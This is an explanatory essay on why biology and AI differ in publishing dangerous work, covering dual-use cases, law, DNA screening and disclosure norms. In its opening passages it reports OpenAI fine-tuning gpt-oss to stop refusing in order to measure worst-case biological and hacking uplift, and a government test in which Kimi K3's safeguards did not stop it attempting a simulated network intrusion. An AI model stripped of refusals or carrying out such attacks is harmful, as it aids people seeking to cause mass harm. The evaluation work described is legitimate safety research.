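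OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained a version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and confirmed that this need not make it less capable. They then trained it further to be as good as possible at tasks relevant to biological threats, with access to the web, and separately at hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release these versions.

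OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the two questions the experiment had to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI answered no to both. It had already judged o3, one of its closed models, to be below "High". On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than an open model from DeepSeek. It fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, it scored below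 o3. Wallace and colleagues also tested the ordinary gpt-oss and found that on most biology tests at least one other open model already did about as well. They concluded that the release might add to what open models could do in biology, but not much.

The comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because OpenAI gave its own model extra training and left rival models as they were. But the company also chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, with its internal safety group reviewing the results. The experiment estimated what a skilled attacker could do in 2025, but the weights will remain available as techniques improve. And gpt-oss passed partly because it was not OpenAI's most capable model. The company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from the same summer, as "High" in biology, so an open model of equal ability would have failed.

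Wallace and colleagues also looked at reducing biological training data as a precaution. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without this reduction. Removing part of the relevant data therefore achieved little, although this does not show that removing nearly all of it would fail.

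Governments have begun to run such tests themselves. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 after Moonshot had launched it as a service but before it published the weights, and released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulation had no defenders and started with the attacker already inside the network, so a well-protected company would be a much harder target.

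The two agencies could not have prevented the release, and TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack* confirms that Moonshot later published the weights. Governments do not always report their results so quickly. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI had tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were then held up for months while the Commerce Department hesitated. Test results that come out after the weights can still warn defenders, but they cannot inform the decision to publish.

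AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. This gap suggests how much warning defenders might get. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated network attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives less weight to the seven-month figure, which rests on fewer tests, and thinks its methods slightly underestimated the open models.

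AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare before others can use the same capabilities without safeguards. It does not claim that the gap will keep shrinking. In April 2026 two closed models showed some of the largest advances in cyber capability that the institute had seen, and its July study could not show how soon open models would match them. Kimi K3's results suggest that it had not matched them by July. The gap also does not reflect price. At advertised rates, one long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with the weaker model.

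### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places fewer requirements on most open models than on closed ones. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two requirements if they publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they also must not charge for the model.

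The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of such models, open or closed, must notify the Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could stop official downloads of open weights in Europe but could not retrieve copies people had already made.

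American federal law does not require developers to test a model or get a licence before publishing its weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration restricted exports of the most advanced closed weights, under a rule that mainly concerned chips, but it exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the official explanation that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave other countries a reason to favour open models, because the controls did not apply to them. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

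The order to Anthropic in June 2026 had a similarly lopsided effect. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes it as the first US use of export controls on an AI model itself. It covered two closed models, which Anthropic could still monitor and withdraw. Two months later, Cheung and Wang (2026) observed in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the United States had no legal tools for regulating published weights. Dutch officials, by contrast, had demanded that Fouchier get an export licence before he published his paper.

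California has gone further than the federal government. A state law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, report on each new model's risks and tell the state about serious incidents. It makes no exception for open weights. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Its drafters limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control because developers who published weights could not otherwise have complied.

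China, where most of the leading open models come from, may become stricter than either. Cheung and Wang expected it to let companies release basic models freely, require a security review for advanced ones, and allow the most sensitive to be offered only within China. President Xi Jinping had called for both open source and tighter security in a speech in July, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against overlooking the call for security.

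On 16 October the Chinese commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and it took comments until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models containing restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or an API. Exporters of open-source technology would get a simplified licence. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models. The proposal leaves out technology that is already public, so models whose weights people can download now would remain available.

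## What a reader needs to reproduce published work

Anyone can use an open-weight model the same day they download it, whereas a paper about a virus gives the reader only a description of the virus. This difference in how easily readers can turn a publication into a working capability may explain why the two fields treat openness differently. If so, we would expect the field whose publications are easier to use to be more careful about what it publishes.

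In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people who want to misuse it or people who want to prevent misuse. Both were at the University of Oxford, and they were responding to the argument over GPT-2. In their framework, how much publication helps attackers depends on what they would have known anyway and what they can do with new knowledge.

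### Who gains from a publication

Counterfactual possession is the chance that attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or wait for another researcher to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the last possibility, along with the related excuse that a paper adds little to what is already in print. If everyone reasons that someone else will publish soon, everyone publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that a researcher instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

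This rule is demanding, and OpenAI broke it by releasing the full GPT-2 partly because others had released similar models. But the rule addresses small increases in danger that add up over many releases.

Attackers must also find the research, understand it and be able to apply it. Applying it may require much more than the paper contains, such as money, equipment and other knowledge, or it may require nothing else. Knowledge meant for defence can help attackers too, as when the design of a detector shows how to avoid detection.

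Shevlane and Dafoe conclude from these two factors that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it themselves.

Publishing some kinds of knowledge helps a wider range of people than publishing others. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very able people when it is published, while a ready-made program for breaking into computers helps people with almost no skill. A single AI release can contain several things that help different people. The scientific idea matters most to experts who had nearly reached it themselves. The code matters more to less skilled people, because experts could write their own from the paper. The weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model.

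Lewis and colleagues add that the number of attackers of each kind matters. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, sharing something easy to discover may be safe, since they probably know it already. If there are many unsophisticated attackers, sharing the same thing may be risky, because many of them would not have discovered it themselves. They also point out that a dangerous project usually requires several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest one to find is the most hazardous to publish. That piece may be a laboratory technique rather than a result.

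### Rebuilding GPT-2

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated that GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 to train, based on 32 specialised chips running for a week at about $8 per chip per hour (quoted in Willison, 2026). The two Brown University students who reproduced the model later in 2019 estimated that their own computing cost about $50,000.

By January 2026, Karpathy could train a model that scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a measure that combines 22 tests. Training took about three hours on one machine with eight chips and cost about $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 each year.

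| Way to get a model like GPT-2 | Cost | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Train the original, 2019 | About $43,000 | 7 days on 32 chips |
| Copy it from the paper, 2019 | About $50,000 | Not reported |
| Train an equivalent, January 2026 | About $73 | 3 hours on 8 chips |
| Download the weights | Nothing | None |

At four bytes per parameter, the full GPT-2 takes up about 6 gigabytes. A home connection of 100 megabits per second can download that in about eight minutes.

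The training costs leave out people's time and any failed attempts, so they understate what it takes to reproduce GPT-2 from scratch. But Karpathy's code and the Brown students' dataset are both public, so the skill needed has fallen along with the price. The students are a good example of the Goldilocks zone because they would probably not have invented GPT-2 but could rebuild it.

Publishing GPT-2's weights saved a reader about $50,000 in 2019 and would save about $73 now. OpenAI could delay the model's spread only briefly by withholding the weights.

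The saving is much larger for the best current models. Even the well-funded attacker OpenAI imagined when it tested gpt-oss could not have built a comparable model. Publishing such a model gives its abilities to people who could not otherwise have come close to them.

### The horsepox synthesis

In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published an account of how Ryan Noyce and David Evans, scientists at the University of Alberta, had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, which the world had eradicated by 1980. The virus they made was no threat to people or horses, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus*, but the worry was that someone might use the same approach to bring back smallpox. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) accepted that this risk made their work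 dual-use research of concern.

The team bought the DNA from a commercial firm for about $100,000 and had infectious virus by the summer of 2016, as Michigan Public (2018) reported. That sum excludes labour and is about twice what the Brown students' computing cost, so the two projects' expenses were not very different.

People disagree more about how much skill the work takes. A World Health Organization report said it "did not require exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills, significant funds, or significant time". Evans told a reporter that it "takes a tremendous amount of technical skill", according to Popular Science's *It’s easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*. He and Noyce wrote that anyone repeating it would need advanced training, "insider knowledge" and facilities that few people can use. They added that the methods sections of modern papers leave out details that experts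 already know.

Evans had a motive to stress the difficulty, since critics were accusing him of helping terrorists. But DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, largely agreed with him. They thought the technical demands would rule out several kinds of attacker. They also thought his paper gave useful guidance only to experienced people, who would still need time, money and much trial and error, and that it was not a "recipe" for smallpox. The Alberta team had relied partly on methods it had already used on a related virus.

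By contrast, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, a history from June 2026, describes the protocol as something many molecular biologists could carry out. Both views may be right. Those biologists are a large group to rely on to keep a secret, but the group excludes nearly everyone who might want to cause a catastrophe.

Nobody has a reliable count of the people with such skills. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at MIT, guessed that perhaps 30,000 scientists could build a pandemic flu virus if someone supplied the DNA. The virologist Angela Rasmussen replied that there are thousands of virologists but "far fewer with these skills". Even by Esvelt's estimate, far fewer people could build such a virus than can download a file.

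Biology is also getting cheaper, but less evenly. Noyce and Evans reported that the price of synthetic genes had fallen about 250-fold in ten years. That is comparable to the fall in the cost of training GPT-2, but synthetic genes are only one ingredient, and the cost of a virologist's time and training has not fallen as much.

### Skill that papers leave out

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study weapons programmes, have argued for years that security officials overrate what people can learn from papers. Much of what makes an experiment work is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice, often in one particular laboratory.

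For *Restricted Science* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye interviewed scientists at the J. Craig Venter Institute, who in 2010 had created a bacterial cell controlled by synthetic DNA. The scientists' published article covered the problems with one step in two sentences. That step had failed for two years, and the scientist responsible had nearly given up. Another researcher there sat beside the expert and did the same procedure with the same materials, but got only 20 successful results to the expert's 2,000.

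They also cite Vogel's research on the New York laboratory that made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002. A scientist who had worked there for six years could not repeat his work after returning to Belgium. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* draws on interviews with the same group and reports that repeating the synthesis was slow and difficult even for virologists who knew the system.

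Past weapons programmes had similar trouble, even with state funding. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye report that the Soviet Union needed 20 years and three institutes to develop an antibiotic-resistant strain of plague. Scaling up production of its anthrax and smallpox weapons took about five years, with large teams that included the people who had designed the strains. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, which examines a former production plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that such work cannot be reduced to "money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure".

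Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, finds that the same obstacles held back two smaller groups, South Africa's programme and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway. She argues that secrecy makes these obstacles worse, because people who are hiding their work cannot easily share what they learn. Aum Shinrikyo tried both chemical and biological weapons, and its chemical attack killed people while its biological efforts failed. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a study of the cult which suggested that chemists may be able to work from documents, while biologists need more hands-on skill.

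Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye think all this makes the fears about the bird flu papers look exaggerated. They criticise the NSABB for interviewing the lead authors but not the scientists and technicians who had done the laboratory work and knew where it was likely to go wrong. This is a fair criticism of any panel judging how easily someone could repeat an experiment.

Three things make the historical evidence less reassuring, though. Much of the Soviet effort went into producing pathogens in large quantities and making them survive release, and a virus that spreads from person to person would depend less on quantity. The programmes also began before anyone could order synthetic DNA. And although the work was hard, the Soviet teams did eventually succeed.

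### Kits, services and laboratory practice

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, the non-profit that helped OpenAI test gpt-oss. They say a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol and spot common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but say the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which American universities teach to more than 100,000 biology graduates a year.

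Most of those graduates had teachers, working equipment and permission to be there, so their number is a poor guide to what someone could learn alone and in secret. But the criticism of the older argument is still valid, because the Venter Institute's two years of failure came from doing something for the first time, and people who copy established work may face fewer such problems.

Companies also sell ready-made DNA and kits for joining pieces of DNA, which replace work that once took a specialist. Automation may replace more of this work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. The person making the request needs much less expertise. But people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in after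 some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells.

### Can AI replace the missing skill?

By early 2025, AI models were doing very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These results did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to get anything done in a laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies had been short or involved ten people or fewer.

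In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a much larger trial, which they ran at the research organisation Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

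Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. Each worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

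The main measure was whether someone completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further overall, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

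So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks after the fact. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The trial is fairly good evidence that AI in mid-2025 did not make beginners several times more successful, but weak evidence on whether it helped them a little.

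Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than anything else, including any single AI model. This fits the tacit-knowledge argument, since a video can show a movement that is hard to put into words. Yet nine beginners, more than half of them without AI, completed the central tasks after at most 156 hours in the laboratory. Few people would have expected that from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked at a task that began with choosing the right pieces of DNA, which people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly because they had requested the right pieces, possibly among others. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone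 on to use the right pieces with a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Many participants therefore failed because their plan was wrong, often due to the AI's bad advice, before their manual skill mattered. The 41% may overstate beginners' skill, since the people who got the plan right were perhaps also more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect a larger effect in a future trial. Testing that prediction would require repeating the trial with current models.

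AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI did better than beginners without it on seven of eight sets of tasks, and better than experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the beginners who used them.

The implications for the risk of an attack are harder to judge. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical future trial in which AI made beginners five times as successful, and associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Beginners may also be the wrong people to test. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more and will come sooner. Shevlane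 and Dafoe's framework supports this, because someone who can almost use a paper needs much less help than a complete beginner.

### DNA orders and computing chips

Information is hard to control once it is public, but using it in either field still depends on things people have to buy. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published sequence will normally order DNA, and someone who wants to train a large model needs advanced chips.

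Five DNA companies formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to check their customers and compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms. The US government issued voluntary guidelines in 2010. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) criticized this screening for not covering most firms. The firms outside the consortium were mostly small, with a combined market share commonly guessed at about 20%, but a determined buyer needs only one of them.

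On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy, with penalties, on buying synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy these materials only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also confirm its customers' identities, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

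The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Some already cost less than $100,000 a few years ago. The machines must not run any job that verified software has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

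The policy does not take full effect until October 2027. Like the gain-of-function policy of July 2026, it does not bind companies, individuals or laboratories that take no federal money. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen private orders too, but they are not required to, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI, a think tank that has developed screening tools, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier. Bills to do this are before both the House and the Senate.

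Even if every DNA order were screened, screening could miss some dangers because it depends on lists of known ones. DiEuliis and Gronvall pointed out that horsepox was not on the lists of regulated pathogens. Still, the content of a DNA order is some evidence of what the buyer intends to make.

Chips reveal much less about their intended use, because the same chip can train a model to translate poetry or to attack computer networks. Export rules therefore have to go by who the buyer is and how powerful the chips are. These rules also can't keep older abilities scarce, because training a model like GPT-2 now takes only eight chips and three hours. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. For chips, this means the rules can slow the training of a new model but do much less once someone has posted the weights,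 because people then need only enough computing power to run it.

A government can still stop someone who has already read a paper from reproducing the work by controlling DNA orders, but it has to use controls on chips mostly before a model is public.

### Why is biology the stricter field?

On this evidence, reproducing published work is usually harder in biology, which is a reason for biologists to worry less than AI developers about what they publish. But biologists must get risky experiments approved in advance, while in most countries an AI company can give away a powerful model without approval.

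The size of the possible harm explains part of the difference in attitudes. A one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people has the same expected toll as the certain death of ten. A small group of capable readers can therefore justify more caution than a large one, if the worst the small group could do is bad enough. In 2019 this accounted for much of the difference, because OpenAI was worried about spam and fake news while the NSABB was worried about something worse than the 1918 flu. It accounts for less now, because the worst outcome from an open AI model could also be a pandemic. Developers test these models for the help they might give to someone making a biological weapon.

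Irreversibility does not explain the difference at all. Nobody can recall an escaped virus, a published paper or a set of downloaded weights.

A biology paper is at best a recipe, and biologists publish nearly all their recipes, just as machine-learning researchers do. A finished model is more comparable to a live culture. American law requires anyone who holds certain pathogens to register, and no virologist would send them to every stranger who asked. Biologists therefore guard their finished products more closely than their papers, which is roughly what one would expect given how much work it takes to reproduce a result from a paper. AI developers who publish weights are the exception. They can argue that a pathogen is dangerous to everyone near it, while most people use a model for harmless things, but that argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

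None of this explains the review of experiments, because an experiment can cause an accident even if nobody reads about it. Shevlane and Dafoe's main framework deals with deliberate misuse, though they suggest it could also apply to careless users. In biology, the readers best able to repeat a dangerous experiment are other professional laboratories. The need for tacit knowledge stops most terrorists but not these laboratories, some of which will have accidents.

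The ease of copying AI models is a reason to review them more before training. A laboratory can keep a dangerous virus in a freezer for years, and stealing it requires physical access, whereas a model is a file, and LLaMA leaked about a week after its release. If ease of reproduction determined how each field behaved, it would be AI developers who needed approval before they began.

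## Whether disclosure helps defenders

Publishing a danger also informs the people who might be able to reduce it. If a software company can repair a flaw within weeks of learning of it, publication may prevent more harm than it causes, even though any hacker can read the same report. Publication helps only attackers if nobody can act on the warning. Biologists and AI developers may differ over openness because defenders in the two fields can do different things with what they learn.

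### What defenders can do with a warning

Shevlane and Dafoe consider both what attackers gain from a publication and whether defenders would have known about the danger without it. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, and nearly worthless when a technology has one obvious misuse. They also ask how many more people will look for a solution because of the publication.

Defenders may not find a fix for a disclosed weakness. A small change removes some weaknesses, but others are part of a system's basic design. Publishing a uranium centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs, but it would not have helped anyone build a better bunker. Defenders can sometimes detect an attack that they can't prevent.

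For disclosure to help, a solution must also reach the people at risk at a price they will pay. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by correcting its code once, but flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was for each building to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people routinely published such findings.

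A warning can also give attackers ideas, even without technical details. Lewis and colleagues report that Japan took the Geneva Protocol's ban on biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and that this inspired it to develop its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme.

### How computer security came to favour disclosure

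Most software has a vendor, a company or group of volunteers that maintains it and can fix flaws by releasing a patch. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately before publishing. The main disagreement has been over how long to wait.

Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software. Before it was set up, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to disclose a flaw, because publishing it before there was a patch would expose users to attack. After more than a decade of this, many patches still took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019, since updated). The team therefore set a 90-day deadline, after which it would publish the details even if the vendor had done nothing. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40%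 over seven years. Project Zero is judging its own policy, and vendors may have had other reasons to speed up, but the contrast with the earlier decade is large.

One argument for disclosure is that publishing an unpatched flaw gives attackers little help. A working attack usually combines several flaws, and anyone skilled enough to supply the missing parts could probably have found a substitute for the published one. Defenders gain more from the details because they rarely have time to take a patch apart to learn what it corrects, as attackers will.

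The 90-day period became a convention. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's usual practice as publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. But security researchers keep flaws secret for longer when they are harder to fix. Project Zero waited 216 days before publishing Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws. Many products also share underlying code, so a flaw can affect more than one vendor. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) expects AI-assisted searches of such code to find many more flaws whose disclosure several parties have to coordinate.

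### How AI researchers borrowed the language

OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that a delay of several months was excessive because software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. The Grover team's case for openness was also familiar from debates over software flaws. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his team released CTRL, he accepted that they were dangerous but said that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse, as in information security.

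These arguments are sound for software because the vendor spends the delay writing a patch, which removes the flaw. Nobody could patch GPT-2's ability to produce plausible text. OpenAI spent part of its nine months building a detector, but it recommended against relying on it alone. Changing the length of the delay would not have brought a solution any closer, so Gokaslan's comparison gives no reason to prefer one month to nine.

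### Biology has no vendor

A programmer who moves into biosecurity may find the caution there strange, even suspicious. Good practice in computer security includes attacking a new system to see whether it breaks, publishing a detailed account of how it broke so that others can find similar flaws, and releasing tools that search for flaws automatically. Good researchers also treat being told "you don't need to know that" as a reason to find out.

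Disclosing flaws is an acceptable risk in computing because vendors repair them, other programmers learn to avoid them, and users have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves until a fix arrives. None of this is true of a newly discovered way to make a virus more dangerous. Nobody maintains the human immune system or can update it, so a biologist who publishes a way around a vaccine has no company to pressure with a 90-day deadline. A new vaccine may take years or never come, as with HIV, which still has none. In the meantime, people may have to protect themselves by avoiding each other, which is enormously expensive.

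Most biologists do not share this caution, as their publication record shows. Their older habit of openness developed when the main threats were natural diseases, which cannot use published research to cause more harm.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders is a partial exception. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can add a newly discovered dangerous sequence to the list they check orders against. A researcher could report the sequence to them privately, much as a software researcher reports a flaw to a vendor, and the updated list would protect everyone at once. But it works only against people who have to buy their DNA from a company that checks.

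### Weighing defence against attack

Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison comes down to a subtraction:

**Security benefit of publication = harm prevented by better defence − harm added by better attack**

The first term, the harm prevented, is the harm people would suffer without publication, multiplied by the chance that publication leads to a remedy and by the share of the harm that the remedy stops. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the calculation.

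| | Harm expected without publication | Chance of a remedy | Share of harm it stops | Harm prevented | Harm added | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 100 | 95% | 80% | 76 | 20 | +56 |
| Pathogen finding | 100 | 20% | 50% | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| Text-generating model | 100 | 50% | 30% | 15 | 25 | −10 |

Publishing the software flaw reduces harm overall because a patch is likely and most users install it. If the patch could prevent only 20% of the harm, publication would prevent 19 units of harm and add 20, so even in this case the benefit depends on people installing the patch.

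By this calculation, publishing the pathogen finding does more harm than good, but someone who is optimistic about medicine can reverse the result. With an 80% chance of a drug that stops 60% of the harm, publication would prevent 48 units of harm and add 40. For the text-generating model, OpenAI's critics disputed how much harm publication would add. If attackers can easily copy the model, publishing it might add only 5 units, and the balance becomes +10. People who agree on the method can therefore still disagree about whether to publish.

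The units may also differ in size. One unit might be a thousand dollars for the software flaw and a thousand lives for the pathogen. This does not change whether a balance is positive or negative, but it makes a mistake about the pathogen much more harmful. The subtraction also leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, which Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately set aside.

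### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a mousepox virus they had altered killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people feared that someone could alter smallpox in a similar way to defeat the vaccine.

According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Publication could help prevent such accidents without a drug or a vendor, since other laboratories could avoid the experiment, but it would help only with accidents. Critics answered that information about manipulating smallpox could only endanger society, and a second group at the same institution said the result was predictable and nobody should have attempted the work.

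Some experts credited the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompting work on drugs against smallpox. There is some evidence for this. *Ectromelia Virus Infections of Mice as a Model*, a review of methods for testing such drugs, describes the altered virus as one way to test them in animals with severely weakened immune systems, in which it is harder for drugs to work.

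But the new drugs had another cause, the fear of bioterrorism that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the same year as the mousepox paper. *Use of a Recombinant Vaccinia Virus Expressing Interferon Gamma for Post-Exposure Protection* gives that fear as a reason for developing treatments and does not credit the mousepox result. *Development of ST-246® for Treatment of Poxvirus Infections* (Jordan, Leeds and colleagues, 2010) describes how the drug tecovirimat came from a large search for compounds that block vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine. That search did not depend on the mousepox paper. The paper probably gave drug developers a tougher test and another argument for funding, but crediting it with the drugs would be too generous.

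Tecovirimat was still in development in 2010, nine years after the paper. That is many times longer than software researchers' usual deadline for leaving users exposed. Lewis and colleagues think the case for raising the alarm has to be stronger here than usual, because a smallpox virus that resists the vaccine could threaten civilisation.

### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013, California's public health department withheld a toxin's genetic sequence, and the result counted against secrecy. Its researchers had found what seemed to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in over 40 years, in bacteria from a baby with botulism. In their tests, the available antitoxins did not work against it. After consulting several federal agencies, they published the discovery without the sequence, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* waived its usual rule that authors deposit sequences in a public database.

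The microbiologist David Relman supported this in an accompanying editorial. Smithsonian Magazine's *There’s a New Breed of Botulism* reports the argument that the bacterial strain and the sequence would both pose serious risks until someone had created an antitoxin, shown that it worked and deployed it. This resembles the old rule in computer security of waiting for a patch, however long it takes, except that a software vendor gets the details of the flaw. Other botulism researchers complained that without the sequence or the strain, they could not check the claim or look for a remedy.

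The CDC waited two years for the strain, according to GBH's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Tests on mice and nerve cells then showed that the antitoxin in the government's emergency stockpile worked against the toxin, a hybrid of two known types. CIDRAP reported that Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC's study, guessed that the California researchers had used an older, less potent military antitoxin.

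The first alarm had some basis, though. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, notes that existing antitoxins neutralise the hybrid between 20 and more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the standard toxins. The stockpile offered protection, but with a smaller margin than the statement "it works" suggests.

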